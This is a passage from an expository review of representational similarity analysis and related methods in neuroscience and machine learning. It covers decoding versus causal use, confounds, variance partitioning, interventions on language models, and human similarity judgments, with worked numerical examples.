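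Under the dictum, successful decoding is strong evidence of representation, not proof, so a few counterexamples don't refute it. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more often decoding succeeds when a region represents a feature than when it doesn't. If it succeeded in 90% of the regions that represent a feature and 80% of those that don't, a success would multiply the odds of representation by only 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. Nobody has measured these rates, but Ritchie and colleagues give good reasons to think that the second one isn't small.

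### Links to behaviour

The results for motion count against restricting the dictum to the regions where decoding works best, because motion is decoded best from V1. The dictum could instead require that decoding also predict behaviour. If a classifier and a person do well and badly on the same trials, the person may be using the information that the classifier found.

Ritchie and colleagues think this helps but isn't enough. Activity in V1 can predict whether someone is experiencing a visual illusion, but they don't conclude that V1 represents the illusion, because early processing can affect behaviour by changing later processing. A region can also carry information that correlates with what the brain uses, without the brain using it in that form.

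Ritchie and colleagues propose instead to connect behaviour to the arrangement of the patterns. Psychologists such as Shepard have long modelled people's choices and reaction times using distances between points in a space. If a brain region's activation space implements such a psychological space, the same models should predict behaviour directly from distances between brain patterns. In two studies by Carlson, Ritchie and colleagues, the further a picture's pattern lay from a classifier's boundary between two categories, the faster people categorised it correctly. A standard theory of perceptual decisions predicts this, since evidence far from the boundary is less ambiguous. Ritchie and colleagues also recommend comparing a region's dissimilarity matrix with people's similarity judgments, and they regard such results as promising but not sufficient.

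This is better evidence than a classifier's accuracy because it rests on a theory of how distances lead to responses. But it doesn't fully remove the difficulty they raised. Suppose a region sends the same patterns to two others, only one of which controls the response. Distances in the other will predict reaction times just as well, although nothing uses them.

### Whether the argument applies to RSA

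Since the proposal relies on methods such as RSA, it matters whether RSA has the same weakness as decoding. In some respects RSA does better, because the binary and decimal codes have clearly different dissimilarity matrices. With one unit per decimal digit, every pair of numbers is a Euclidean distance of 1.41 apart. In binary, 6 (0110) and 7 (0111) are 1 apart, whereas 7 and 8 (1000) differ in all four digits and are 2 apart.

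RSA also avoids a problem that Gessell and colleagues find with two-way classifiers. A classifier that has learned to tell cats from dogs mainly by friendliness may confidently label a teddy bear a dog but perform at chance on a rabbit, even though the rabbit is much more like both animals. A dissimilarity matrix could show that the rabbit's pattern is close to those of the cats and dogs and that the teddy bear's is far from both.

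Facchin, in *Neural Representations Unobserved*, goes further and says that the criticisms by Ritchie and colleagues and by Gessell and colleagues don't apply to RSA. But available information may still go unused, as the Paris and Oslo networks show. Suppose the next layer in both networks receives input only from the first unit, which responds to the cat, the dog and the lorry with 1, 1 and 5 in Paris and with 6, 3 and 6 in Oslo.

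| Pair | Distance in both networks | Difference in the first unit, Paris | Difference in the first unit, Oslo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Cat and lorry | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Dog and lorry | 5 | 4 | 3 |

RSA gives a perfect score, even though from that layer on the Paris network can't distinguish the cat from the dog and the Oslo network can't distinguish the cat from the lorry. The differences that the next layer receives correlate at −0.5. A classifier trained on the Paris patterns would easily separate the cat from the dog, and RSA has the same flaw as the classifier because both count a difference that the network doesn't use.

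CKA is even more closely related to decoding. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) cites a 2024 proof that CKA and several similar measures quantify how well the best linear readouts of two systems agree. A high score therefore shows that linear decoders could extract much the same information from both systems, whether or not either system extracts it itself.

### Proxy vehicles and provisional representations

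The philosopher Adina Roskies gives a more favourable account of RSA in brain imaging. She argues that voxel values can't themselves be vehicles, because a vehicle has to cause things and a voxel value is only the scanner's average over a block of tissue. On her view, the real vehicles are groups of neurons inside the voxels, and voxel patterns are *proxy vehicles*, which show researchers where to look for the real ones. Human voxels and single monkey neurons gave similar matrices for the same photographs despite being measured so differently, which lends her view some support.

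Roskies calls what RSA finds *provisional representations*. They have several marks of representation, including a structure that reflects the stimuli and, often, a place in a series of processing stages. For example, photographs of one person's face from different angles produce dissimilar activity patterns early in the visual pathway and similar ones later on, which suggests that the processing in between extracts the person's identity. But RSA does not show which neurons are the vehicles or whether later stages read out the structure, and Roskies considers the second gap more serious.

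Roskies replies that psychologists accept mental representations on weaker evidence. Shepard's evidence for mental rotation came from reaction times, which do not show where the vehicles are, whereas RSA at least points to a region. The comparison is fair about vehicles. But as Roskies notes, Shepard's rotating images were supposed to explain the reaction times, while many uses of RSA compare one brain region with another and involve no behaviour. She therefore recommends tying RSA to behaviour, for instance by testing whether differences between people's matrices predict differences in their similarity judgments.

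Roskies also thinks that RSA can help identify misrepresentation. Suppose the patterns in someone's inferior temporal cortex arrange animals by how dangerous they are, and the pattern for a mouse lies among those for lions and bears. If earlier regions place the mouse correctly, she suggests, the person is misrepresenting it as dangerous, especially if they also treat it as dangerous.

Gessell and colleagues raise a difficulty for any such reading. They imagine an experiment in which all the living things are small and all the non-living things are large. A classifier trained on the labels "living" and "non-living" then puts a cow among the non-living things. A researcher who used those labels would call this an error in how the brain represents the cow, but one who had labelled the same pictures by size would find the cow where it should be. Similarly, the mouse is in the wrong place only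 if the arrangement is about danger rather than, say, what the person finds hard to ignore. The arrangement can't settle which of these it is about, but the person's behaviour could help.

Gessell and colleagues conclude that good evidence of neural representation will probably require both better theory and interventions on the brain, such as stimulating neurons with light or electrodes. They point out that neuroscientists have long taken certain neurons in visual cortex to represent the tilt of a line, but that according to a rival theory, predictive coding, the same neurons signal the difference between the input and what the brain expected.

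Facchin's doubts are about the vehicles of representation. He starts from Gładziejewski's account of structural representation, on which a single vehicle must resemble its target in structure and guide action through that resemblance. A dissimilarity matrix isn't in the brain, so it can't be the vehicle. The activity patterns it summarises are in the brain, but a region, like a hidden layer, produces only one at a time, and Facchin argues that things that never exist together can't be parts of one vehicle. He also warns that two patterns may be similar because the same process is at work and not because they represent similar things. A smiling face and a puppy could evoke similar activity because the person likes both.

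If Facchin is right, RSA doesn't reveal maps in the brain in the way some philosophers have claimed. But second-order resemblance, as defined earlier, holds between sets of vehicles and sets of targets, and Facchin allows that such a resemblance might help to fix what each pattern represents. The patterns don't have to occur together for the relations among them to matter, because the connections that read them persist. If these connections produce similar effects from similar patterns, the distance between today's pattern and yesterday's affects what happens next.

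### Interventions on artificial networks

Artificial networks remove several of these obstacles. Researchers can record every unit, so they don't need proxies for the vehicles. They can also run a network twice on the same input, change some of its activations in the second run, and attribute any difference in the output to that change.

Experiments of this kind show that information decodable from a layer may not affect the network's output, while information that is hard to decode may affect it. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) examined a language model that had to infer how expert its conversation partner was. A classifier could decode the partner's expertise best at layer 8, but changing the encoded information there had no effect on what the model wrote. Such changes began to affect the text only near layer 36. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied networks that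 count the objects in an image. In the final layer, a classifier could decode the count from the activations for the objects, but replacing those activations did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them changed the answer, although a classifier could recover little about the count.

Two experiments from 2026 tested similarity structure in particular. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences of nested brackets such as ([{}]), in which each closing bracket must match the last one still open. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each position draws on earlier positions through weights called *attention*. The nesting forms a tree, and the distance between two brackets is the number of steps between them in the tree. The researchers tested for second-order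 resemblance by looking for a part of activation space in which the distances between a network's states match the distances in the tree. They found a modest match, with a correlation of 0.35.

They then removed the activation directions that carried these distances and compared the damage with the damage from removing the same number of random directions.

| Directions removed (of 64) | Accuracy lost, tree-distance directions | Accuracy lost, random directions |
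|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0 points | 19.7 points |
| 4 | 0.6 points | 30.1 points |
| 8 | 1.5 points | 48.5 points |
| 16 | 31.6 points | 62.5 points |

When Sharma and colleagues instead blocked a network's attention from each closing bracket to its matching opening bracket, accuracy on distant pairs fell by about 97 points. Blocking a random link lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. They conclude that the networks rely on the link between matching brackets and not on the distances.

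The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is stronger than for the second. The researchers measured the distances in the output of the last layer, but the crucial attention step happens inside that layer. If they also removed the distances from its output, as they seem to have done, they did so after the network had found the correct bracket. In a further test, they removed the same directions from the vectors used to compute attention, and attention to the correct bracket fell by 0.78 or more, from nearly 1. This suggests that the distances may matter before the output, but the researchers give no comparison with random directions, and removing eight random directions elsewhere had already reduced accuracy by almost half. So the network does not use the tree distances in the last layer's output, and may or may not use them earlier.

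In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) found a more positive result. They asked the language model Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and averaged its activations for each answer. The averages for the seven days formed a loop in calendar order. The model's answers formed a loop too, because the probability it gave to wrong days went mostly to the days just before and after the right one.

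Distances along the two loops correlated at 0.99 for days of the week and 0.89 in a similar test with months. RSA would normally use straight-line distances between activations, which matched the answers less well, at 0.89 for days and 0.53 for months. An ordinary dissimilarity matrix would therefore have measured the wrong relation for months.

To test whether the loop matters, Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the model's activations with a series of points on the way from one day to another. When the points followed the loop, the model's preferred answer moved through the days in between. When they followed a straight line, the answer jumped between non-adjacent days. The total deviation from the model's normal answers was 0.34 along the loop and 0.93 along the straight line for days, and 0.36 and 1.09 for months.

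The orderly sequence of days is weaker evidence than it looks, because Wurgaft and colleagues drew the loop through each day's average activations in calendar order. A path along it from Tuesday to Friday would have passed through Wednesday and Thursday even if the days had been scattered at random. The points between the averages are more informative. The model's answers there stay close to ones it normally gives, so the later layers respond in similar ways to neighbouring points on the loop. The experiment therefore supports a role for the distances between neighbours, but not for the straight-line distance between days on opposite sides of the loop.

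Wurgaft and colleagues found the same smooth transitions with an arrangement the model had only just learned. They assigned unrelated words to the squares of a grid and gave the model the sequence of words from a long random walk on it. The model's activations came to mirror the grid, and steering along one dimension of the grid shifted the predicted word along that dimension and barely along the other.

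*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of task to test what else four other language models could use such an arrangement for. It calls a representation *inert* in a given context if it is present but does not causally affect the response. The models reliably predicted a valid next word when they could continue the walk. They did much worse when the walk was in a user's message and they had to begin a separate reply, even though their activations mirrored the grid equally well in both cases.

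In another test, the prompt gave examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two squares below it, and the models had to apply the rule to a new word. On a four-by-four grid, they got about 40% right. Some scored above 75% when the prompt gave the coordinates of every word, so the rule wasn't the main obstacle. Lepori and colleagues tested behaviour and did not alter any activations, so they can't rule out that the models used the arrangement a little. Still, a dissimilarity matrix that matches the grid is compatible with a model that can use the grid to choose its next word but not to answer a question about it.

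## Confounds and rival models of the same similarity structure

The grid experiments found networks whose states mirrored a grid that the networks could barely use. A match in similarity structure can also mislead when two systems respond to different features that happen to vary together in the items a researcher chose, because the systems will then arrange those items alike.

*Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2023) describes two systems, one that registers only how surfaces reflect light and one that registers only overall shape. Balloons and light bulbs are alike in both reflectance and shape, and dogs differ from them in both. The table gives invented scores out of ten for these objects and two others.

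| Object | Roundness | Gloss |
|---|---|---|
| Balloon | 9 | 9 |
| Light bulb | 8 | 7 |
| Dog | 2 | 1 |
| Tennis ball | 9 | 1 |
| Chrome tap | 2 | 9 |

Among the balloon, the light bulb and the dog, the pairwise differences are 1, 7 and 6 in roundness and 2, 8 and 6 in gloss. These correlate at 0.98, so a system that registers only roundness would appear to match one that registers only gloss. For the same two systems, replacing the light bulb and the dog with the tennis ball and the tap gives differences of 0, 7 and 7 in roundness and 8, 0 and 8 in gloss, which correlate at −0.50.

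A *confound* is a feature that accompanies the one a researcher is studying. Dujmović and colleagues call a confound *second-order* if the distances among items on one feature mirror their distances on the other. This condition is stronger than requiring both features to predict an item's category, and it is the one that produces a high RSA score.

### Networks that classify by a single pixel

Dujmović and colleagues first demonstrate the effect with two formulas. One system's similarities depend on the straight-line distance between two inputs, and the other's depend on the angle between them from the origin. If the inputs form clusters around (1, 8) and (8, 1), the clusters are far apart by either measure, and the two systems' matrices correlate highly. Clusters around (1, 1) and (8, 8) are the same distance apart but lie in the same direction from the origin, and the correlation is low.

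They then tried the same thing with image-recognition networks. They trained an ordinary network on small photographs in ten categories, such as dogs and ships, and others on the same photographs with one added pixel, whose position depended on the category. The networks trained with the pixel learned to classify by it alone. Their accuracy was perfect when it was present and near chance when it was missing, while the ordinary network did equally well either way.

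The researchers also varied the pixels' positions. In one condition, they adjusted the ten positions until the distances between them correlated above 0.90 with the ordinary network's distances between the ten categories. In the others, the two sets of distances were unrelated or negatively correlated. The table shows how closely each pixel network matched the ordinary one.

| Pixel positions | RSA, test images with the pixel | RSA, test images without it |
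|---|---|---|
| Distances follow the ordinary network's | near the noise ceiling | low |
| Distances unrelated | much lower | low |
| Distances reversed | lowest | low |

Two ordinary networks score about this close to the ceiling when compared with each other. A researcher who tested only images with well-placed pixels would therefore have found no difference between a network that relies on the photograph and one that relies on a dot.

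A third experiment replaced the ordinary network with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques. The researchers positioned small white patches so that their spacing followed the distances between eight categories in the monkeys' recordings. They trained networks from random starting weights so that nothing learned from photographs could contribute. These networks matched the monkeys' cortex as well as a network trained on natural images did (p = 0.38 for the difference). In the supplement to *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, the patch networks scored higher when the researchers compared individual images instead of category averages.

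In both experiments, the researchers built the match into the stimuli, so the results show only that such a confound is possible. The fourth experiment is harder to dismiss because the researchers placed the pixels without looking at any brain data. It used the 92 photographs from Kriegeskorte and colleagues' comparison of monkeys and humans. The pixel positions followed the ordinary hierarchy of the categories, with the pixels for living things close together and separate groups for faces and bodies. Networks that relied on these pixels matched human inferior temporal cortex about as well as a network trained on natural images (p = 0.65), and better than networks with randomly placed pixels.

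Any feature whose distances follow the category hierarchy could therefore produce that level of match. Colour and texture are plausible candidates, since cats are more like dogs than like ships in many ways. Kriegeskorte and colleagues guarded against one version of this problem by recomputing their correlation among animate objects alone. That check would probably not detect the pixel networks, because their pixels also separated faces from bodies and people from animals.

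Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that confounds explain any published result. Malhotra and Bowers (2024) come closer, finding in recordings from monkeys that a good part of networks' success at predicting responses in inferior temporal cortex came from the backgrounds of the images rather than the objects. They measured prediction of neural responses, not RSA, but the backgrounds had not been designed as a confound. Grujičić concludes in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* that RSA leaves open whether such networks work the way the brain does.

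Someone who shares Edelman's or Churchland's view could reply that a system's states get their meaning from their relations to one another, so two systems with the same arrangement of states have the same content, whatever features they use. The pixel networks complicate this reply because they match the ordinary network on images with the pixel but not on images without it. Anyone who takes the arrangement to be the content must therefore also say which images should be used to determine the arrangement.

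### Splitting the explained variance

Researchers who suspect a particular confound can put the rival features into one regression. *Variance partitioning* splits what several models explain into the share unique to each and the share they have in common. Suppose that a model matrix for shape explains 0.30 of the variance in a brain region's dissimilarity matrix, a model matrix for gloss explains 0.25, and both together explain 0.35. Then:

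- unique to shape: 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.10
- unique to gloss: 0.35 − 0.30 = 0.05
- common to both: 0.30 + 0.25 − 0.35 = 0.20

More than half of what the models explain is common to both, and the regression can't assign it to either. A feature can have a common share even if the region doesn't respond to it. If the region responds only to shape, and the two model matrices correlate at 0.58, gloss will still explain 0.30 × 0.58², or 0.10, because it correlates with shape. If the region responds only to gloss, shape will explain 0.10 for the same reason. The common share is 0.10 in both cases, and it could also come from a third feature that correlates with the other two, such as whether an object is manufactured. Entering shape into the regression before gloss would assign the common share to shape, and the opposite order would assign it to gloss, but the order is only the researcher's choice.

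The unique shares are more informative, but they can still mislead. Suppose the region's matrix matches the true shape matrix exactly, but the researchers' ratings of shape are rough, so the matrix built from them correlates with the region's at only 0.8. Gloss correlates with the region's matrix at 0.6 because it is correlated with shape, and with the rough ratings at 0.48. The shape ratings alone then explain 0.64 of the variance in the region's matrix, and the ratings and gloss together explain 0.70. This leaves gloss with a unique share of 0.06 even though the region does not represent it.

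### Functions, objects and network features in scenes

The method suits scenes because many of their properties occur together. Forests, for example, are enclosed and full of vertical edges, and beaches are open with a clear horizon. *Distinct contributions of functional and deep neural network features to representational similarity* (Groen, Greene and colleagues, 2018) compared three models of scenes. The first used the actions that people said they could carry out in each scene (its "functions"), the second used the objects that people listed, and the third used activations from a late layer of AlexNet, an image-recognition network.

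They reduced the confounding before collecting any data. They sampled repeatedly from a large collection to find 30 kinds of scene for which the three model matrices correlated at only 0.23 to 0.26. Twenty people saw the scenes during fMRI and, on another day, arranged them on a screen by similarity. The three models together explained 50.3% of the variance in the average arrangement. The table gives each model's unique share as a percentage of the variance all three explain together, for the arrangements and for two brain regions that respond strongly to scenes.

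| Share of explained variance | People's arrangements | Parahippocampal place area | Occipital place area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | 37.6% | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Objects | 1.4% | 5.3% | 2.3% |
| Network features | 29.0% | 71.1% | 68.9% |
| Common to two or more | 32.0% | 23.3% | 26.2% |

In ordinary RSA, all three models correlated significantly with the parahippocampal place area, but only the network features still did once the researchers accounted for the other models. Functions mattered a good deal to how people grouped the scenes but made almost no unique contribution in either region. To test whether people had paid too little attention in the scanner, the researchers had eight people silently name each scene, and the result was much the same.

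Two areas elsewhere in the brain did correlate with functions. The kinds of scene that stood out most in those areas were mainly shown in photographs of people doing things, so the areas may respond to bodies or movement, which controlling for the two rival models didn't rule out. Activity in these areas also didn't correlate with how people arranged the scenes.

The careful selection of scenes had the side effect of increasing the unique share of network features in people's categorisations. In an earlier study with 311 kinds of scene, that share was only 7.1%. When Groen and colleagues reanalysed that study's data using only their own 30 kinds, it rose to 28.0%. The task and the people were the same, so the increase came from the choice of scenes.

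The network's 71.1% is also hard to interpret, because functions and objects are properties of scenes, while layer 7 of AlexNet is a set of units that respond to many properties at once. The result counts against explaining the region's activity by functions or objects, but it doesn't show which properties of the scenes do explain it.

### Removing what the inputs share

Networks can also match because they received the same inputs. If two photographs are similar pixel by pixel, almost any network's early layers will respond to them similarly. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, correct for this by subtracting the part of each network's similarity table that the inputs predict:

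corrected table = **K** − *α***K**₀

Here **K** is the network's similarity table, **K**₀ is the table for the raw inputs, and *α* is the multiple of **K**₀ that fits **K** best. Suppose three pairs of images have input similarities of 2, 1 and 0, and one network gives them similarities of 9, 2 and 1 while another gives them 7, 6 and 1. The cosine between the two networks' values is 0.88, but most of this agreement comes from the images. *α* is 4 for both networks, and subtracting 8, 4 and 0 leaves 1, −2 and 1 for the first network and −1, 2 and 1 for the second, which have a cosine of −0.67.

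In Cui and colleagues' demonstration, the first layers of two networks with random weights had a CKA of 0.99, while a trained network and a copy trained further on similar pictures had only 0.95. After the correction, the trained pair scored higher, as one would expect, with 0.72 against 0.43 for the random pair. The demonstration used 20 images, so some of the 0.99 may come from the bias in uncorrected CKA when units greatly outnumber items.

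The correction helped most in the early layers. In the fourth of eight blocks, corrected CKA distinguished all 50 pairs of trained networks from random ones, while ordinary CKA distinguished at most 28%. From the fifth block on, neither distinguished more than 4%. The correction also removes only what depends linearly on the similarity of the raw inputs. Gloss and shape are not simple functions of pixel differences, so most of a confound between them would remain.

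Another control removes the *leading principal components*, the directions in activation space along which a system's responses vary most, before computing RSA. A match that depends on one or two dominant features should then disappear. Parra (2026), in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, applied this control to 25 small language models trained on simple English stories or various forms of computer code. The English models' matrices correlated with those from people's brain responses to one set of sentences at up to 0.14, while the code models reached at most 0.07, about the same as models with random weights. The English models kept their lead after the leading components were removed. With two other sets of brain data, though, models trained on machine code had the highest RSA scores. The control therefore supports the English advantage only for the first set of sentences and doesn't establish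 a general likeness between English-trained models and brains.

### Why simple features dominate

Removing the leading components makes sense only if they carry the confound and not the feature of interest. Which features they carry depends partly on how easy each feature is to compute. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two independent features of a list of 32 binary digits: an easy one, the value of a single digit, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The networks learned both perfectly.

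The researchers measured a feature's strength as the share of activation variance they could predict from its value alone. In the layer before the output, this was over 50% for the easy feature and about 5% for the hard one. Both features are present in half the items, which makes their contributions to squared distances proportional to the variance, so a difference in the easy feature adds about ten times as much to the squared distance between two items as a difference in the hard one.

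One cause is that networks learn easy features first, and whatever they learn first takes up more of the variance. When Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on the hard feature beforehand, the gap narrowed but did not close. The other cause is that networks can compute a hard feature in several ways. The simplest example is "exactly one of X and Y is 1". One network might have a unit for "at least one" and a unit for "not both", and output 1 when both are active. Another might have units for "X only" and "Y only", and output 1 when either is active.

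| X, Y | Correct answer | "At least one", "not both" | "X only", "Y only" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | no | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | yes | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0 | yes | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | no | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

Both networks always give the right answer. The network with the units "at least one" and "not both" responds identically to the two cases where the answer is yes, while the other responds identically to the two cases where it is no. Their distances correlate at −0.79. Networks that compute the same thing can therefore have very different similarity structures. This is a separate problem from confounds, which can make networks look alike when they compute different things.

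*Representation Biases*, a later paper by Lampinen, Chan, Hermann and Yuxuan Li, extends this to RSA. A network trained on both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to networks trained on the easy one alone, and very different from networks trained on the hard one alone. Networks trained only on hard features were less similar to one another than to networks trained on easy features of the same inputs. *Representation Biases* notes that if brains had the same bias, people's matrices might match mainly on the simple features, and a model could reach the noise ceiling while missing features that everyone computes in their own way.

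### The choice of items

The remaining choice is which items to compare, and researchers make it before applying any formula. In *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) measured how much this choice matters in a case where they knew the right arrangement independently. Vowels differ mainly in the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract, which phoneticians can measure from a recording, so each vowel has a position in a plane. They tested how well 27 representations, including trained speech models, simple sound measurements and untrained networks, reproduced the distances among vowels in fifteen languages.

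The trained models' reported lead over the simple sound measurements was 0.0545. But if two analysts each picked five English vowel categories at random, the leads they reported would differ by 0.146 on average, more than two and a half times the lead. Going from five categories to 28 changed the lead by only 0.005, so it depended on which vowels the analysts picked rather than how many. Merging the 28 English categories into twelve favored the weaker representations, raising the scores of the six weakest by 0.12 and the six strongest by only 0.03.

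The choice of measure mattered less than the choice of vowel categories. RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance ranked the 27 representations almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.97, though these fell to between 0.78 and 0.91 without the untrained networks and other controls. Khaous and Wisniewski conclude that the field has spent a decade on the less important decision. Their own results weaken this conclusion a little, because model rankings were fairly stable when the analysts picked fourteen categories (0.93) and broke down only with five (0.54). They could also test the choice of vowels only in English, because the other languages had too few categories.

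Researchers can also use the choice of items to tell rival models apart. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte proposed this in *Controversial stimuli* (2019), named for images on which rival models respond differently. The balloon, the tennis ball and the tap are such stimuli for shape and gloss. Variance partitioning tries to separate two features after the data are collected, when most of what they explain may be shared. Well-chosen stimuli keep that overlap small from the start. In *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (2024), Dujmović and colleagues argue that researchers who use RSA to compare networks with people will have to manipulate the images in this way. The method works only for rivals that someone has thought of, and natural photographs differ in far more ways than anyone can list.

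### What a controlled match shows

In an earlier version (2022) of *The pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, Dujmović and colleagues suggest that RSA is good for rejecting models but misleading for selecting them. Any correct model of a system has to reproduce its similarity structure, but many incorrect models may reproduce it too. Stimuli for which rival models predict different similarities reduce this problem, because the results can then rule out some of the models. For example, if a brain region responds more similarly to a balloon and a tennis ball, which are both round, than to the balloon and a tap, which are both glossy, gloss can't explain its similarity structure.

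A match that survives such tests supports the claim that, over the range of objects tested, the distances between the region's states vary with roundness and not with the rival properties. This claim goes beyond the two tables being compared, because it predicts how the region will respond to new objects, such as a matt balloon, and could turn out false. An intervention is needed to find out whether later stages use those distances.

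Testing the pixel networks with the pixel moved or missing also narrows down what their states could be about, because it shows that a state follows the pixel rather than the dog. More than one candidate may remain, as with Fodor's dogs and horses. Every dog in training had the pixel in the same place, so if someone adds that pixel to a photograph of a ship and the network answers "dog", its state could be correctly representing the pixel or misrepresenting the ship as a dog. But the test has ruled out that the network recognises dogs by how they look, which its near-perfect match with an ordinary network had seemed to show.

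## Human similarity judgments as the standard of comparison

Khaous and Wisniewski could score speech models against measured resonances, but no instrument measures how similar a camel and a sofa are. For most kinds of things, researchers instead ask people to judge similarity, and use those judgments as the standard for how a network should arrange the things it represents.

### Collecting the judgments

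The simplest method is to have people rate pairs. For *Is my "red" your "red"?*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) recruited 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 colour-blind people, most of whom probably had trouble telling red from green. Participants saw pairs from a set of 93 colours and rated how different the two looked, from 0 (very similar) to 7 (very different). There are 4,371 pairs, counting each colour paired with itself. Nobody rated more than 162, so the researchers pooled many people's answers to fill one dissimilarity matrix.

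Arranging items is quicker than judging them pair by pair. In *Decoding face recognition abilities in the human brain*, 32 people dragged 49 pictures within a circle on a screen so that pictures with similar shapes lay close together. One such arrangement gives the distances between all 1,176 pairs. But the distances must fit in a plane, where at most three items can be equally far from one another, so researchers often have people rearrange smaller groups and then combine the results.

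The largest collection uses a choice among three. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* describes THINGS, a database of 26,107 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. People saw three of the objects and picked the one least like the other two. About 1.06 billion trios are possible, and the 4.7 million recorded choices cover less than half of one per cent of them, so a model has to fill in the rest. It gives each object a list of non-negative numbers, takes the dot product of two lists as the objects' similarity *s*, and adjusts the lists until they predict people's choices. For an apple, a pear and a hammer,

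P(hammer is the odd one out) = e^*s*(apple, pear) / [e^*s*(apple, pear) + e^*s*(apple, hammer) + e^*s*(pear, hammer)]

If the three similarities are 2, 0.5 and 0.3, the model expects people to pick the hammer 71% of the time. A version with 66 dimensions per object predicts single choices almost as well as the noise in people's choices allows, according to *Distributed representations of behavior-derived object dimensions in the human visual system*. Many of the 66 dimensions are easy to interpret, such as "red", "round" and "animal-related".

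### What a human standard assumes

Pooled judgments describe an average person, but people differ. In 2014 the neuroscientist Ian Charest and colleagues scanned people on two days while they looked at photographs of personally meaningful and unfamiliar objects. Each person's matrix from inferior temporal cortex stayed stable between the two days and differed from other people's. It predicted how that person judged the objects' similarity and, for the personally meaningful objects, what was distinctive about those judgments. *Activity in perirhinal and entorhinal cortex predicts perceived visual similarities* reports that activity in these two regions of the medial temporal lobe matched a person's own judgments better than another person's.

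Distances among a person's brain responses match that person's own similarity judgments better than other people's. This is better evidence than Shepard and Chipman had that judgments follow distances among internal states, because everyone in such a comparison judges the same pictures, so features of the pictures can't easily explain the better match. But judgments follow these distances only loosely. *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation* reports that distances in human inferior temporal cortex were closer to those in monkeys than to people's judgments. The human distances correlated with the judgments at 0.60 among pictures of human faces and bodies, but there was no evidence of a correlation among human faces alone.

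A network that matches people's similarity judgments resembles people in that respect, but it may not represent the things being judged accurately. Wavelengths of light fall on a line from violet to red, but people arrange colours in a wheel, with violet next to red. Two surfaces with quite different reflectance spectra can look identical, because typical eyes have only three types of cone. A network that arranged surfaces by their full spectra would represent them more accurately but match people's judgments less well. With objects there is usually no spectrum to check against, so we again face Goodman's question of which respects count. People who find a dolphin more like a shark than like a cow are using a reasonable standard, but a zoologist uses a different one.

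### Networks and the odd one out

*Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) tests networks on the odd-one-out task. For each trio of pictures, the network's odd one out is the picture left after pairing the two with the closest patterns, and the score is how often this matches people's choice. Guessing would match people's choice a third of the time. Larger networks trained on ImageNet, a big collection of labelled photographs, classified pictures better but did not consistently agree with people more often. Dimensions of human similarity judgments related to food and animals were easy to recover from the networks' patterns, but those related to sport or royalty were not.

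Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences*, compared 27 networks with the matrix of human similarity judgments from THINGS. RSA scores differed little between training methods. Networks trained to name pictures correlated with people at about 0.4, as did most of those trained on unlabelled pictures. CLIP networks, which learn to match pictures with captions, reached about 0.5. Broad distinctions, such as the one between animals and vehicles, could account for much of scores like these.

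### Matching without labels

RSA pairs each stimulus in the network's data, such as a camel, with the same stimulus in the human data before comparing the two sets of distances. *Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport* does not use this pairing and instead searches for the one that makes the two sets of distances fit best. It is a practical version of Churchland's proposal to rotate one network's shape until it fits another's.

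Suppose a person's similarity judgments put red and orange 0.2 apart, orange and blue 0.7 apart, and red and blue 0.9 apart. A model has three unlabelled points, with distances of 0.7 between *x* and *y*, 0.3 between *x* and *z*, and 1.0 between *y* and *z*. For each of the six ways to match the points to the colours, we add up the squared differences between corresponding distances. The table shows the matches with the smallest, second-smallest and largest totals.

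| *x* | *y* | *z* | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| orange | blue | red | 0.02 |
| red | blue | orange | 0.14 |
| blue | orange | red | 1.00 |

With 93 colours there are about 10¹⁴⁴ pairings, far too many to try. The method therefore allows split assignments. It looks for a table Γ, in which Γᵢₖ is the share of item *i* assigned to point *k*, that minimises

Σ (*D*ᵢⱼ − *D*′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

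over all *i*, *j*, *k* and *l*. *D* and *D*′ are the two dissimilarity matrices, and every item and every point gets the same total share. The computer starts hundreds of times from random tables, with an extra term that favours spread-out assignments, and keeps the table with the smallest sum. Only then do the researchers look at the labels. The *matching rate* is the percentage of items whose largest share went to the same item in the other system.

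This test did separate Takahashi and colleagues' networks. Some CLIP networks matched about 20% of the 1,854 objects correctly, and one matched 26.2%; chance is about 0.05%. A few of the networks trained to name pictures reached about 10%. No network trained only on unlabelled pictures beat chance, although these networks had respectable RSA scores. Takahashi and colleagues infer that fine-grained agreement with people depends on linguistic information.

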